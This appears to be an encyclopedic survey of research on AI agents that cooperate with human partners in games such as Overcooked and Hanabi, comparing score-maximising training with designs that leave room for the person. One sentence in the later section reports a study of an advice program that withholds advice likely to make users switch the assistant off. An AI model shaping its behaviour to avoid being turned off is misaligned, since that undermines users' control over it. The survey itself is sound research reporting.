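# Human-centred AI agents: adapting to a human partner versus maximising task performance

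## What it means for an AI partner to adapt, to perform and to be liked

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI agent work on one task and share its result. The agent may be a robot, a computer-controlled player in a video game or a software assistant. Researchers disagree about how such an agent should behave. Some build task-maximising agents, which they design or train only to raise the task score. Others build human-centred agents, which they design to also take account of the partner's intentions, contribution or goals, even when doing so does not raise the score. The disagreement matters because people can refuse to work with a partner they dislike, however well it performs.

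Much of the research on people and AI concerns a different arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) lists the roles of people and AI in teams that researchers have studied. In many of them, the AI supplies a prediction or recommendation and the person makes the final decision. In one, the AI predicts whether something is a deepfake, and the person may then change an earlier answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the general case, in which a decision-maker has some private information about an uncertain state of the world, receives a signal from an AI, and then acts. The AI can affect the result only through the decision of that person, who can disregard a signal they distrust.

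When an agent acts for itself, its partner has to work around what it does. If it takes the last clean dish, for example, the partner has to cook without that dish. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) use the word "collaboration" only when the person and the AI both take actions that directly influence the outcome. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) argues that once a machine makes its own decisions, how to divide, connect and order its decisions and the person's becomes a more pressing design question than whether the AI should replace or assist the person. It also argues that the outcome to measure is their joint performance.

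### The game that both players share

Researchers usually model the situation as a two-player cooperative Markov game, which Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) define in *Who is Helping Whom?* as follows. There is a set of states, each a description of the world at one moment, and a set of possible actions for each player. At every step both players act at once. A transition function gives the next state, and a reward function gives a number that both players receive. Each player follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. With H for the human and A for the agent, the aim is to make the expected return as large as possible:

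$$J(\pi_H, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t)\right]$$

The formula adds up the rewards that the pair earns from their joint actions, counts later rewards somewhat less using the discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1), and averages over all chance outcomes. In some versions, part of the state is hidden. In the games used in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), each player has a limited field of view and the partner may walk out of it, so a policy has to rely on the history of what its player has seen and done.

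The formula contains two policies, and the designer controls only one. The best agent for one person may therefore be a poor agent for another. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with a small decision tree. The agent goes left because a perfect partner would then choose the branch worth 8. The actual partner makes a mistake, and the pair gets 1, the worst outcome in the tree. In a competitive game, the same kind of mistake helps the agent. In the paper's competitive example, the agent plans for a flawless opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake.

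Much of the evidence comes from two games. One is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, built by Carroll and colleagues, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Every delivery earns both players the same reward, and in most of the kitchens the cooks can easily get in each other's way.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI. Two to five players see everyone's cards except their own and try to build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses a scarce token to give a hint about the colour or rank of a partner's cards. The team scores at most 25 points.

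Human training partners are slow and expensive. The cheapest substitute is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Its weakness is that the copies share habits. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents that meet face to face and must pass each other. One can go left and the other right, or the reverse, and either convention works as long as both follow it. A self-play agent may learn one convention and never see the other. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for working well with a partner the agent has not met in training. Hanabi researchers also report cross-play scores, which they obtain by pairing separately trained agents.

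The other common substitute is a human model, a program that predicts or imitates what a person will do. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing Overcooked together, about 16 games for each kitchen, and trained a network to predict a player's next action from the current situation, a method called behaviour cloning. They split the recordings in two and made two models per kitchen, one for the agent to train with and one to stand in for an unknown person at the test. The models were crude, and some kept repeating a useless action, such as walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck model move at random.

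### Four ways to build the partner

An agent can ignore the person when it plans and revise its plan only when the world changes, for instance when a target disappears because the person has caught it. The baseline agent of Mayer and colleagues works this way, receiving no information about which target the person has chosen.

Adaptation is a change in the agent's behaviour in response to what the person does. Some agents adapt to raise the task score. Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to earn as much as possible with a pool of partners who differed in habits and skill. The partners' policies stayed fixed, so only the agent adjusted, and its reward did not include the partner's experience. The robot cook in *NestRL* (2026) adapts for the same purpose, and should deliver more soups from one episode to the next as it observes its partner. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent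 Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) call even this kind of adaptive agent "self-centered", because it adjusts to people only to complete the task.

Other agents leave room for the person by following a fixed rule, and the designer decides beforehand what counts as considerate. In a game about catching moving targets, Mayer and colleagues designed one agent that never plans to take a target the person has already picked, whether or not this helps the score at the time.

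The remaining possibility is to reward the agent for the person's own goals. Gao and colleagues write this objective as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[G + \alpha \, G^H\right]$$

where G is the return from the task, G^H measures how far the person reaches goals of their own, and α sets the weight of those goals. Their illustration has a coin, an obstacle, and an agent that alone can move the obstacle. The agent can push it towards the person and fetch the coin, or pull it out of the way so that the person can fetch it. The task is complete in both cases, but only in the second has the person done anything.

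A person's goals can also matter for an agent built only to maximise the score. In an Overcooked example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, although this earns no extra reward. An agent trained to maximise the score with partners who have no such preferences keeps adding onions. The mixed soup matches no order and earns nothing, so failing to adapt lowers the team's score as well as annoying the player.

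### When giving way costs points

A hypothetical example shows when adapting to a partner and maximising the score lead to different choices. Two targets are worth 12 and 8 points, and the person heads for the 12. Suppose first that each player can reach only one target and that the agent is faster. If the agent also goes for the 12, it arrives first, nobody catches the 8, and the team scores 12. If it leaves the 12 to the person and takes the 8, the team scores 20, so adapting also maximises the score here.

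Now suppose the person is too slow to reach the 12, but the agent has time for both targets. If the agent gives way, it takes only the 8, the 12 escapes, and the team scores 8. If the agent takes both, the team scores 20.

In practice the agent will often be unsure whether the person will reach the 12-point target if the agent leaves it alone. Let *p* be the probability that they do. Giving way then yields 8 + 12*p* points on average. If the agent has time for only one target, it could instead take the 12-point target and get 12 points for certain, so giving way is better for the score whenever *p* is above one third. If the agent has time for both, it could get 20 points by taking both, so giving way loses 12(1 − *p*) points on average.

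An agent that adapts for the score makes this comparison and gives way only when doing so raises the expected team score. An agent that follows a rule against touching the person's target makes no comparison. An agent that is also rewarded for the person's points adds those points to the team's when it compares its options. With α = 1 and time for both targets, it values giving way at 8 + 12*p* for the team plus another 12*p* for the person, and it gives way when *p* exceeds one half because the total is then more than the 20 it expects from not giving way. At *p* = 3/4 it gives up 3 team points on average so that the person can expect 9. The table shows the average team score for each design, assuming that the agent judges *p* correctly.

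| Design | Each can reach one target | Agent can reach both, person too slow | Agent can reach both, person succeeds three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the person | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Adapt for the score | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leave room by rule | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| Reward the person's points (α = 1) | 20 | 20 | 17 |

So the conflict arises only with the rule and the extra reward, and even there it depends on the situation. The team score also cannot be used to choose between the designs when the agent has time for both targets and the person is certain to reach the 12, because the team then scores 20 whatever the agent does. The agent can take all 20 points, or take 8 and leave 12 for the person. A task-maximising agent has no reason to choose the second option, although the person may care a good deal about it.

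The second row depends heavily on the assumption that the agent judges *p* correctly. An agent that overrates its partner will leave targets that nobody catches, and one that underrates its partner will take targets it should have left.

### Measures of performance and of liking

The team score is what the pair achieves together: deliveries in Overcooked, completed cards in Hanabi or, for Mayer and colleagues, the share of available points caught. Where the game credits points to individual players, researchers can also report each player's score and the score inequality, which is the absolute difference between the two players' scores. In the last case above, the inequality is 20 under one division and 4 under the other.

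Overcooked credits each delivery to both cooks, so the score doesn't show who did the work. In some kitchens neither cook can make soup alone, but in others one can do the whole job while the partner stands idle. Biswas and colleagues therefore count constructive interdependencies, cases in which one player's action enables an action by the other and the object involved ends up serving the goal. For example, one cook leaves an onion on the counter and the other puts it in the pot. They paired agents with their own copies in a kitchen where one cook is enough. Two of the agents reached the same reward of 120, but one did so with about 10 constructive interdependencies and the other with fewer than 2.

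Likability, the degree to which people rate an agent favourably or choose it as a partner, has no natural unit, and each study measures it in its own way. Rating scales are the most common method. Mayer and colleagues asked people how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with eight statements, including "The bot and I were a team" and "The bot was fun to play with". Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, used eight statements about Hanabi partners and combined the scores for six of them, on topics such as trust, predictability and mutual understanding, into a teamwork rating. *NestRL* has people rate how adaptive and how proactive the agent was, which measures whether the agent seemed to adapt more than whether people liked it. An agent that scores well on one of these scales may not score well on another.

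Comparisons require less interpretation. Mayer and colleagues used a forced choice, in which the participant plays with two agents and must say which one they prefer. Strouse and colleagues let people place their preference between two partners on a five-point scale, which also records how strong the preference is. Siu and colleagues asked separately which bot people preferred and which was the better Hanabi player, so participants could name a different bot for each. They also paid a dollar for each point of the average score, so participants had a financial reason to value a partner that scored well.

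These are all stated preferences, meaning that people say which agent they like and nothing further depends on their answer. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, point out that such answers can be affected by experimenter demand, the tendency of participants to give the response they think the researcher wants. In one of their experiments, 301 people each played a round with a single agent and rated its warmth and competence. They were then told there would be one more round and chose whether to play it with the same agent or alone. This choice is a revealed preference because it determined how they played that round.

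A person's choice to keep playing with an agent is still not a pure measure of liking. The game was Coins, in which each player has a separate score and an agent's choice of coins can raise or withhold the person's points, so someone might keep a partner for the money. The choice also depends on the alternative, since a person who would rather play with this agent than alone might still drop it for a better one.

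Finally, Mayer and colleagues judge the differences between their agents by Bayes factors, which are easy to misread. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis, such as "the two agents' team scores differ", than under another, such as "they do not". *Replication of null results* describes it as the factor that turns the odds before the data into the odds after them. Someone who began with even odds would put the probability of a difference at 75 per cent after a factor of 3 in favour of a difference, and at 25 per cent after a factor of 1/3.

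*Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* gives 3 and 1/3 as the conventional limits for a Bayes factor, with only weak evidence in between. Mayer and colleagues use the same limits and call evidence strong above 10 or below 1/10. A factor near 1 barely changes the odds. If a comparison of two team scores produces a factor near 1, the data show neither that one agent is better nor that the two are equal.

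## The view that agents should be trained on the task score

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a measure of how well each trial went. The game computes one automatically at every step, the team score, while ratings can come only from people, who are much slower. Strouse and colleagues trained each of their Overcooked agents for a billion steps. Their study with people was one of the larger ones in this field, with 114 participants who played 20 one-minute games each. Those games totalled about 684,000 steps, less than a thousandth of the training of a single agent. A designer who wanted to train on what people like would therefore need a program that predicts their ratings, and the agent could learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

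Supporters of this view can also argue that people want a high score. Someone who agrees to cook soups with a partner presumably wants soups delivered, and much of what annoys people in a partner, such as blocking a doorway, also lowers the score. Some experiments pay participants according to the score. Strouse and colleagues paid ten cents for every dish served, and this bonus averaged $6.74, more than the fixed payment of $4.

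Nor, on this view, does adaptation need a reward of its own. A designer who does not know who the partner will be can train the agent to maximise the average return J over a whole population P of possible partners:

$$\pi_A^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p \sim P}\left[J(\pi_p, \pi_A)\right]$$

Here π_p is the policy of one partner from the population P. If P contains a single partner, a fixed routine may be the best policy. If the partners differ, the best policy usually has to depend on what the partner does. Suppose half of the partners circle the kitchen clockwise and half anticlockwise. A pair delivers 10 soups when both cooks go the same way and 2 when they keep colliding. An agent that always goes clockwise averages 6 soups. An agent that first watches its partner and then goes the same way loses enough time to make one soup, so it averages 9. Training on the score therefore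 favours the second agent, even though the reward has no term for adapting to the partner.

The argument holds only if the training partners vary in the ways that people do, and it gives reason to expect adaptation only where adapting raises the score. Since 2019, most of the research has focused on the variety of the training partners.

### Why an agent trained with its own copies fails with people

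By the time Carroll and colleagues tested self-play on a cooperative task in 2019, it had produced agents that did very well against human experts in Go, Dota and StarCraft. Self-play fails with a human teammate because the agent trains only with a copy of itself. At first, both copies act more or less at random. When they eventually deliver a soup, say from the upper of two pots, the reward makes both a little more likely to use that pot again, because they are the same program. Each copy now has a partner that favours the upper pot, so using it earns even more reward, and the pair tries the lower pot less and less. Because its partner eventually settles on the upper pot, the agent never learns what to do when a partner fills the lower one.

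Carroll and colleagues observed this in a kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages. Their self-play agents used only the upper pot, while people used both, so an agent would wait for soup at one pot while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a central counter, the agents had learned to travel in only one direction for each part of the job, and they kept bumping into people until the person gave way. Agents trained together on Hanabi developed a private code, in which the hint "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable. No human player would guess that meaning.

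Self-play agents can also coordinate badly with unfamiliar programs. For each kitchen, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ten self-play agents that differed only in the random starting point of their training. In Coordination Ring, these agents averaged 287 points (about 14 soups) with their own copies and 41 points (about 2 soups) with one another. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a separate room, the averages were 500 and 499. But Carroll and colleagues saw agents waiting at the wrong pot in that same kitchen, so a good score with unfamiliar programs may not carry over to people.

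To address this, Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a human model, the network that imitates recorded players, as the second cook. The agent began in self-play and gradually shifted to playing with the model, learning the best response to the model's play. They compared this agent with one trained only in self-play and with one from population-based training, in which several agents learn together and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

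The self-play and population agents scored far lower with a second human model, which they had not trained with, than with agents like themselves. They had trouble matching even a program that simply imitated people. The agent trained with a different human model did much better, though it scored lower than an agent trained with the model used in the test.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). In some cases, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

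The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this was because the participants adapted to the agent. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agent always carried its soup along the same route, even when a person stood in the way. People noticed and learned to keep clear. The score rises when the person adapts in this way, even if the agent does not.

It is also unclear why the human model helped. It may have taught the agent something about people, or it may only have led the agent into a wider range of situations, since it was more erratic than a trained agent. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, because their population agents should also have gained from variety and did not. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance without any human data.

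### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues showed two years later that it could. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, begins by training 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random start, so that they develop different habits. The researchers keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earned about half of the final reward, and the finished one. They then freeze these 96 partners, which differ in skill as well as habits, and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game. The new agent earns 20 points for every delivery and, to help it learn, 1 point for every tomato it places in a pot.

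The weak partners were essential. The table shows the average number of deliveries per game for an agent trained with all 96 partners and for one trained with only the 32 finished ones. Neither agent had trained with any of the test partners.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Program that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
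| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Giving the partners different kinds of neural network brought no further gain, and neither did enlarging the population much beyond 32. Weak partners probably help because of how people play. In the later study, people stood still most of the time, which a fully trained self-play agent rarely does, so an agent trained only with experts has hardly ever played with a partner who pauses to think.

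In the human study, the researchers compared the new agent with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had learned together, and an agent trained with a human model as in Carroll and colleagues' work. Each participant played four games in each of five kitchens and compared two partners after every second game. The new agent delivered the most dishes averaged over the kitchens (p < 0.001 against each of the other agents) and did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. Participants also preferred it to each of the others. The evidence for this preference was strong in the comparison with the self-play agent (p < 0.001) and borderline in the comparison with the agent trained with a human model (p = 0.047).

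The agent's behaviour fits the claim that training on the score produces adaptation. In kitchens with two pots, it used its favourite only about 55 per cent of the time, close to the human figure, while the rival agents strongly preferred one pot. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen but one, which suggests that it and its partner blocked each other less. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

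It was the most consistently preferred agent across the kitchens, but participants sometimes preferred another in two of them, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. Both kitchens put the cooks in separate rooms, so they cannot get in each other's way. Perhaps much of the preference elsewhere came from the agent's skill at keeping clear of people, though Strouse and colleagues did not test this.

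They acknowledge that the method depends on the designer knowing the reward and on the reward staying fixed. If the reward fits poorly with how people approach the task, they write, the method "may well produce subpar partners". A more complicated game might also require an unrealistically large number of partners to cover the possible strategies.

### Working out the partner's strategy during play

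A Fictitious Co-Play agent holds what it learns about its partner only implicitly, in its memory. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes this inference explicit with a method called TALENTS. The method starts from 500 to 700 recorded games between varied agents. One neural network compresses each stretch of 50 steps into eight numbers, and a second is trained to predict the player's next 50 actions from those numbers. Players who behave alike end up with similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups them into a handful of strategies. The second network can also generate new partners that play each strategy. The agent trains with these partners and is given the label of each partner's strategy, so that it learns a suitable response to each.

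With a new partner there is no label, so the agent has to infer one. It gives every strategy c a weight w_c, with all K weights equal at first. At each step it checks how probable each strategy had made the action that the partner actually took, p_c, and updates the weights:

$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\frac{w_c\,p_c^{\,\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^{\,\eta}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

The learning rate η was 0.2 and the sharing rate λ was 0.4. If two strategies start with weights of 0.50 and give the action probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, their weights move to about 0.52 and 0.48. The agent acts on the strategy with the largest weight, so a small lead is enough to determine which one it uses. The last term keeps every weight above a floor, 0.2 in this example, so the agent can switch quickly when its partner changes strategy. When Li and colleagues swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version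 without this term failed to detect the change and earned less for the rest of the game.

Li and colleagues tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. Each of the 119 participants played a four-minute game with each of three agents. These were TALENTS, an ordinary best response to a population of partners, and GAMMA, which also trains with partners from a generative network but does not sort them into strategies. TALENTS achieved a significantly higher team score than both. Participants also filled in questionnaires on workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction. Li and colleagues report significant gains in fluency and trust over the ordinary best response, but not over GAMMA. TALENTS therefore outscored GAMMA without a demonstrable improvement in how people felt about the agent.

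In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, TALENTS did worse with unfamiliar programs than the ordinary best response. It earned 57 points and the best response earned 79 when both had trained with partners of varied preferences. The researchers attribute this to the generated partners, many of which are incompetent or uncooperative. When a kitchen needs both cooks, a bad partner prevents any deliveries, so the agent has no reward to learn from. Varied partners therefore help only if the pair still earns some reward.

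In *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns about a partner over several games. The researchers give each training partner hidden preferences by adding extra reward for particular events in the kitchen. For each partner, they also train an agent to respond to it as well as possible. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then reads records of past games and learns to predict what this ideal responder would do. With a new partner, it starts with an empty record and adds to it after each game, while its parameters stay the same. Here, too, the people who tried the agents preferred the one that adapts. As with TALENTS, the training target is the response that earns the most reward, so the agent takes account of a partner's preferences only because doing so increases the reward.

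### Variety from blocked states and unfamiliar kitchens

Training dozens of partners takes a lot of computation, and independent training runs may still produce partners that behave alike. Kang and colleagues therefore create variety by choosing a state of the game, such as standing at a particular spot, and subtracting a penalty from the partner's reward whenever the game comes close to it. The partner still has to deliver soup, so it finds another way, perhaps by walking round the other side of the counter. The agent trains half of the time with copies of itself and half with these penalised partners, and its own reward includes no penalty. Some states are indispensable, such as the moment of picking up a plate, and blocking them would leave the partner useless. The method therefore estimates how much reward is lost by blocking each state and gradually selects the states with larger losses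 less often.

In Coordination Ring, where self-play agents fell from 287 points to 41 with strangers, agents trained with state blocking fell only from 333 to 316. Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play one-minute games with seven kinds of agent in all five kitchens, without knowing which agent they had. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen. Pairs with a state-blocking agent averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, compared with 2.6 for the next best method, 1.4 for Fictitious Co-Play and 1.2 for self-play. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery. Participants rated state blocking highest on a seven-point scale for how well they and the AI had coordinated as a team.

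Fictitious Co-Play's poor result calls for some caution, because Kang and colleagues gave it 30 partners and 30 million training steps, whereas Strouse and colleagues had used 96 partners and a billion steps. The earliest version of each partner that Kang and colleagues saved had already trained for 10 million steps, so the pool contained no complete beginners, which may have been a large part of why the original worked. The comparison shows that state blocking performs better when training is limited, but not that it would beat Fictitious Co-Play at full scale.

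All the agents described so far trained in the same kitchens they were later tested in. Carroll and colleagues had wanted to train one agent for arbitrary kitchens, because this might force it to learn more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combine this idea with a varied population of partners. They train a pool of self-play partners, including partly trained versions, on many automatically generated kitchens. Then they freeze the pool and train the agent with it, varying both the kitchen and the partner.

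An earlier attempt to combine the two kinds of variety had performed poorly with standard networks. Zhang and colleagues added a second task: predicting the next state of the game from what the agent has seen so far and its own next action. The next state also depends on the partner's actions, so a good prediction requires some knowledge of the partner. The researchers could afterwards infer the partner's skill level from the agent's internal activity. Without the prediction task, the agent coordinated less well with unfamiliar agents.

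In a simpler test, two players had to meet at one of two goals. Agents that had trained with varied locations, but only alongside copies of themselves, coped with new locations. When the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent.

In the human study, 73 participants played a short game with each of six agents in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the counter saves a long walk. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained specifically for them. It still scored significantly higher with people than any other agent. Participants also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to interfere with what they were doing. This is probably the best evidence so far that varied training produces an agent that adapts to people, because the agent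 could not have memorised a routine for either kitchen.

### Leading the partner to a better routine

Maximising the score does not always mean following the partner. If the person has fallen into a poor routine, the team may gain more when the agent draws them into a better one. Sheng and Paleja take this approach in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026). They first train a pool of varied teams, with extra reward for an action that makes it more likely that a teammate will soon do something useful. A predictor then learns to recognise which team in the pool the current play resembles. Each team m has a quality S(m) between 0 and 1, based on its past score, and the predictor gives the probability p(m) that the current play belongs to that team. The estimated quality of the play so far is

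$$Q = \sum_m p(m)\,S(m)$$

During training, the agent earns a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose the play looks 70 per cent like that of a team of quality 0.4 and 30 per cent like that of a team of quality 0.9. Q is the weighted average, 0.55. If the proportions later reverse, Q rises to 0.75, and the increase of 0.20 determines the bonus. A person playing with such an agent may end up doing the adapting. All the extra rewards are ultimately meant to raise the score, and none depends on what the partner would like to do.

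The human study was small. Ten people each played alone with the agent, and ten pairs played with it as a third cook. Sheng and Paleja compared it with GAMMA and with MEP, a population method that rewards partners for behaving differently from one another. With one person, the steering agent scored significantly higher in one kitchen of three, a long assembly line, with 251 points against 217 for MEP and 174 for GAMMA. With two people, it scored significantly higher in Forced Coordination, with 479 against 435 and 423. The differences in the other kitchens were not significant. In questionnaires, participants still reported trusting machine teammates less than human ones, and Sheng and Paleja conclude that a higher score alone does not remove this difference in trust.

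### Where higher scores and better ratings coincide

In the studies by Strouse, Kang and Zhang and their colleagues, the agent with the highest score also received the best overall ratings or was the preferred partner. This supports the task-score view, because it suggests that people do not have to choose between a partner they like and one that performs well. But when scores and ratings rise together, it is hard to tell why people liked the agent. An agent that keeps out of the way produces more soup and is also less irritating, so participants may have liked its considerate behaviour or simply liked doing well.

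One comparison by Strouse and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. People preferred the agent trained with a human model to the agent from the population of 32 (p = 0.003), although the agents did not differ significantly in deliveries. Something other than the number of soups must have mattered to them. The preferred agent's behaviour may have been easier to read, but the study can't identify the reason. In Hanabi, the link between scores and ratings is even weaker.

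A related doubt is that an agent can evidently score well while making little use of what its partner hands over. In Kang and colleagues' study, the second-best method was E3T, which trains an agent with copies of itself that sometimes act at random. E3T came close to state blocking in deliveries, with 2.6 per game to 2.9, but its agents received passed items only 0.7 times per game, compared with 2.2 for state blocking. Other researchers have also found high-scoring agents that ignore offers of cooperation. Someone who likes to work by passing things may well notice the difference. One participant in Strouse and colleagues' study moved more slowly than the agents, and so preferred partners that would let them hand over tomatoes and plates.

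These studies compared agents that were all trained for the score, so the results show that people tend to prefer a well-trained task-maximising agent to a poorly trained one. None of the studies was designed to test whether people would prefer an agent that left them more of the work at the same score, or how many points they would give up for one. Testing that would require comparing a task-maximising agent with one that deliberately leaves more of the work to the person, with team scores close enough that they could not explain the preference. It would also help to let people choose their partner for another game, since Carroll and colleagues measured only the score, and the other five human studies described here in detail relied on ratings or stated preferences.

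## The view that agents should make room for their human partner

Other researchers want the agent to leave its partner something worthwhile to do, whether or not this raises the score at that moment. One reason is that an agent adds nothing to the result if nobody wants to use it. *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) applies the same concern to AI advice. Its program for choosing when to offer advice uses a model of when people switch an assistant off and on again, so it can hold back advice that would probably lead the person to switch the assistant off.

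What the person gets out of the work also matters, because a fast agent that takes every good opportunity leaves its partner with little to do but watch. A designer can make room for the partner by restricting what an existing planner may choose, without collecting human data or retraining the agent.

The most direct test of this view is an experiment by Mayer and colleagues. They compared an agent that pursues points regardless of its partner with agents that deliberately leave some points alone, which the Overcooked studies did not do. They wanted to know what makes people prefer one agent to another, and whether an agent must lose as much in performance as it gains in approval. Three of the researchers work at the University of California, Irvine, and four at the Honda Research Institute USA, which paid for the research and took part in designing the study and analysing the data. They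 declare no competing interests and have published the data and the game's code.

Mayer and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in February 2025 and revised it in October. The journal version, published in February 2026, reports the same results for the original experiment and adds a second experiment with 93 new participants. Its wording is also a little more cautious in places. For example, the preprint's claim that the design of the most successful considerate agent "caused" people to score more became "presumably caused" in the journal.

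### A game in which every point belongs to someone

In the game, targets cross a circular area in straight lines at constant speeds. The person and the agent each control a coloured square. Every target moves between 1 and 50 per cent slower than the players and is worth between 0 and 15 points, with low values more common than high ones. To catch a target, the person clicks on it, and the program steers their square to the point where the two paths meet. The person can change course on the way, and any other target on the route also counts. If the chosen target is too far away to catch, the square ends up at the edge and stays there until the person clicks on something else.

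A coloured cross-hair marks each player's current target, so the person can see where the agent is heading. Both players try to maximise the team score, but, unlike in Overcooked, the screen also shows each player's individual score.

The program keeps calculating the path of a caught target and releases a replacement only when the original would have left the area, so a quick agent empties the screen. Mayer and colleagues ran the game with a maximum of either 5 or 15 targets present at once. With a maximum of 5, the agent can easily take a large part of what the person could have caught, while with 15, both players usually have plenty to choose from.

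The researchers recruited 300 US residents online and analysed the 287 who gave complete responses. Each received $5 for about 25 minutes, regardless of score. Participants played a three-minute round with each of two agents, rated both on the eight statements, then had to choose one and explain the choice in writing. They then repeated these steps at the other target setting, where the same two agents appeared in different colours so that participants would judge them afresh. The researchers varied the order of the agents and of the settings.

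### One planner and five partners

All five agents use the same planner. It goes through every possible sequence of up to three targets and works out where the agent and the targets will be at each stage. It then adds up the points, counting later catches for less:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 0.9^{K_i}\, v_i, \qquad n \le 3$$

Here v_i is the value of the i-th target in the sequence, and K_i is the number of new targets that the planner expects to have entered by that time. The discount allows for the chance that something better will appear. For example, a plan that yields 10 points now and 8 points after two new targets have appeared is worth 10 + 0.81 × 8, or about 16.5. Mayer and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.9 because it performed well in simulations with different numbers of targets.

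The agent constantly recalculates its plan but switches only to a plan that is at least 20 per cent better, which in this example means a value of about 19.8. The researchers chose this threshold after pilot studies in which participants found the agent erratic when the threshold was lower and rigid when it was higher. So even the agent meant to represent pure task performance was adjusted to how people perceived it.

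That agent, called Ignorant, plans without information about which target the person is chasing, so its best sequence may well begin with that target.

Omit receives the person's current target, works out which other targets the person will catch on the way there, and excludes all of them from its own planning. If the person clicks elsewhere, the agent can consider the abandoned target again. The other three agents follow the same rule and add to it.

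Divide splits the circle in two with a line perpendicular to the direction from the person to the centre, and considers only targets it can catch in the half without the person. The line moves as the person moves. Delay waits before choosing a new target, for a time based on a running average of the person's last five response times, so the agent no longer wins simply by deciding faster. Bottom-Feeder reverses the targets' values and pursues the least valuable ones, leaving the valuable ones to the person.

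Putting some targets off limits to an agent can never improve the agent's best plan at that moment. The team gains only if the person does more with those targets than the agent would have. Bottom-Feeder's rule looks irrational from the agent's side, but it could suit a person who takes all the valuable targets.

### Who scored, and whom people chose

Ignorant scored more points than any other agent, both with few targets and with many, and people scored lowest when they played with it. With few targets, people scored higher with each of the four considerate agents than with Ignorant (Bayes factors above 100). They scored highest with Delay, followed by Divide. With many targets, people's scores varied less between agents and were highest with Bottom-Feeder.

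The team scores were less favourable to the considerate agents. With few targets, teams with Ignorant scored highest, with Omit's close behind. With many targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, though the Bayes factor was between 0.4 and 1, which does not establish that the two were equal. Teams with the other three agents were further behind, because the partners' gains did not make up for the points the agents gave up.

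Mayer and colleagues report which agent people chose in every pairing. Each table entry is the percentage of people who chose the row agent over the column agent, first with few targets and then with many.

| Chosen agent | Over Ignorant | Over Omit | Over Divide | Over Delay | Over Bottom-Feeder | All pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | – | 18 / 29 | 24 / 14 | 21 / 21 | 18 / 29 | 20 / 23 |
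| Omit | 82 / 71 | – | 57 / 29 | 77 / 65 | 44 / 84 | 65 / 62 |
| Divide | 76 / 86 | 43 / 71 | – | 38 / 52 | 39 / 61 | 49 / 68 |
| Delay | 79 / 79 | 23 / 35 | 62 / 48 | – | 33 / 52 | 50 / 54 |
| Bottom-Feeder | 82 / 71 | 56 / 16 | 61 / 39 | 67 / 48 | – | 67 / 44 |

Ignorant lost every pairing at both settings. Bottom-Feeder was the favourite when targets were few and Divide when they were many, but neither stayed popular at the other setting. Only Omit was popular at both settings and had a team score close to Ignorant's. Some of Omit's wins were easy wins over Ignorant, but it also won about 59 per cent of its comparisons with the other three agents at each setting.

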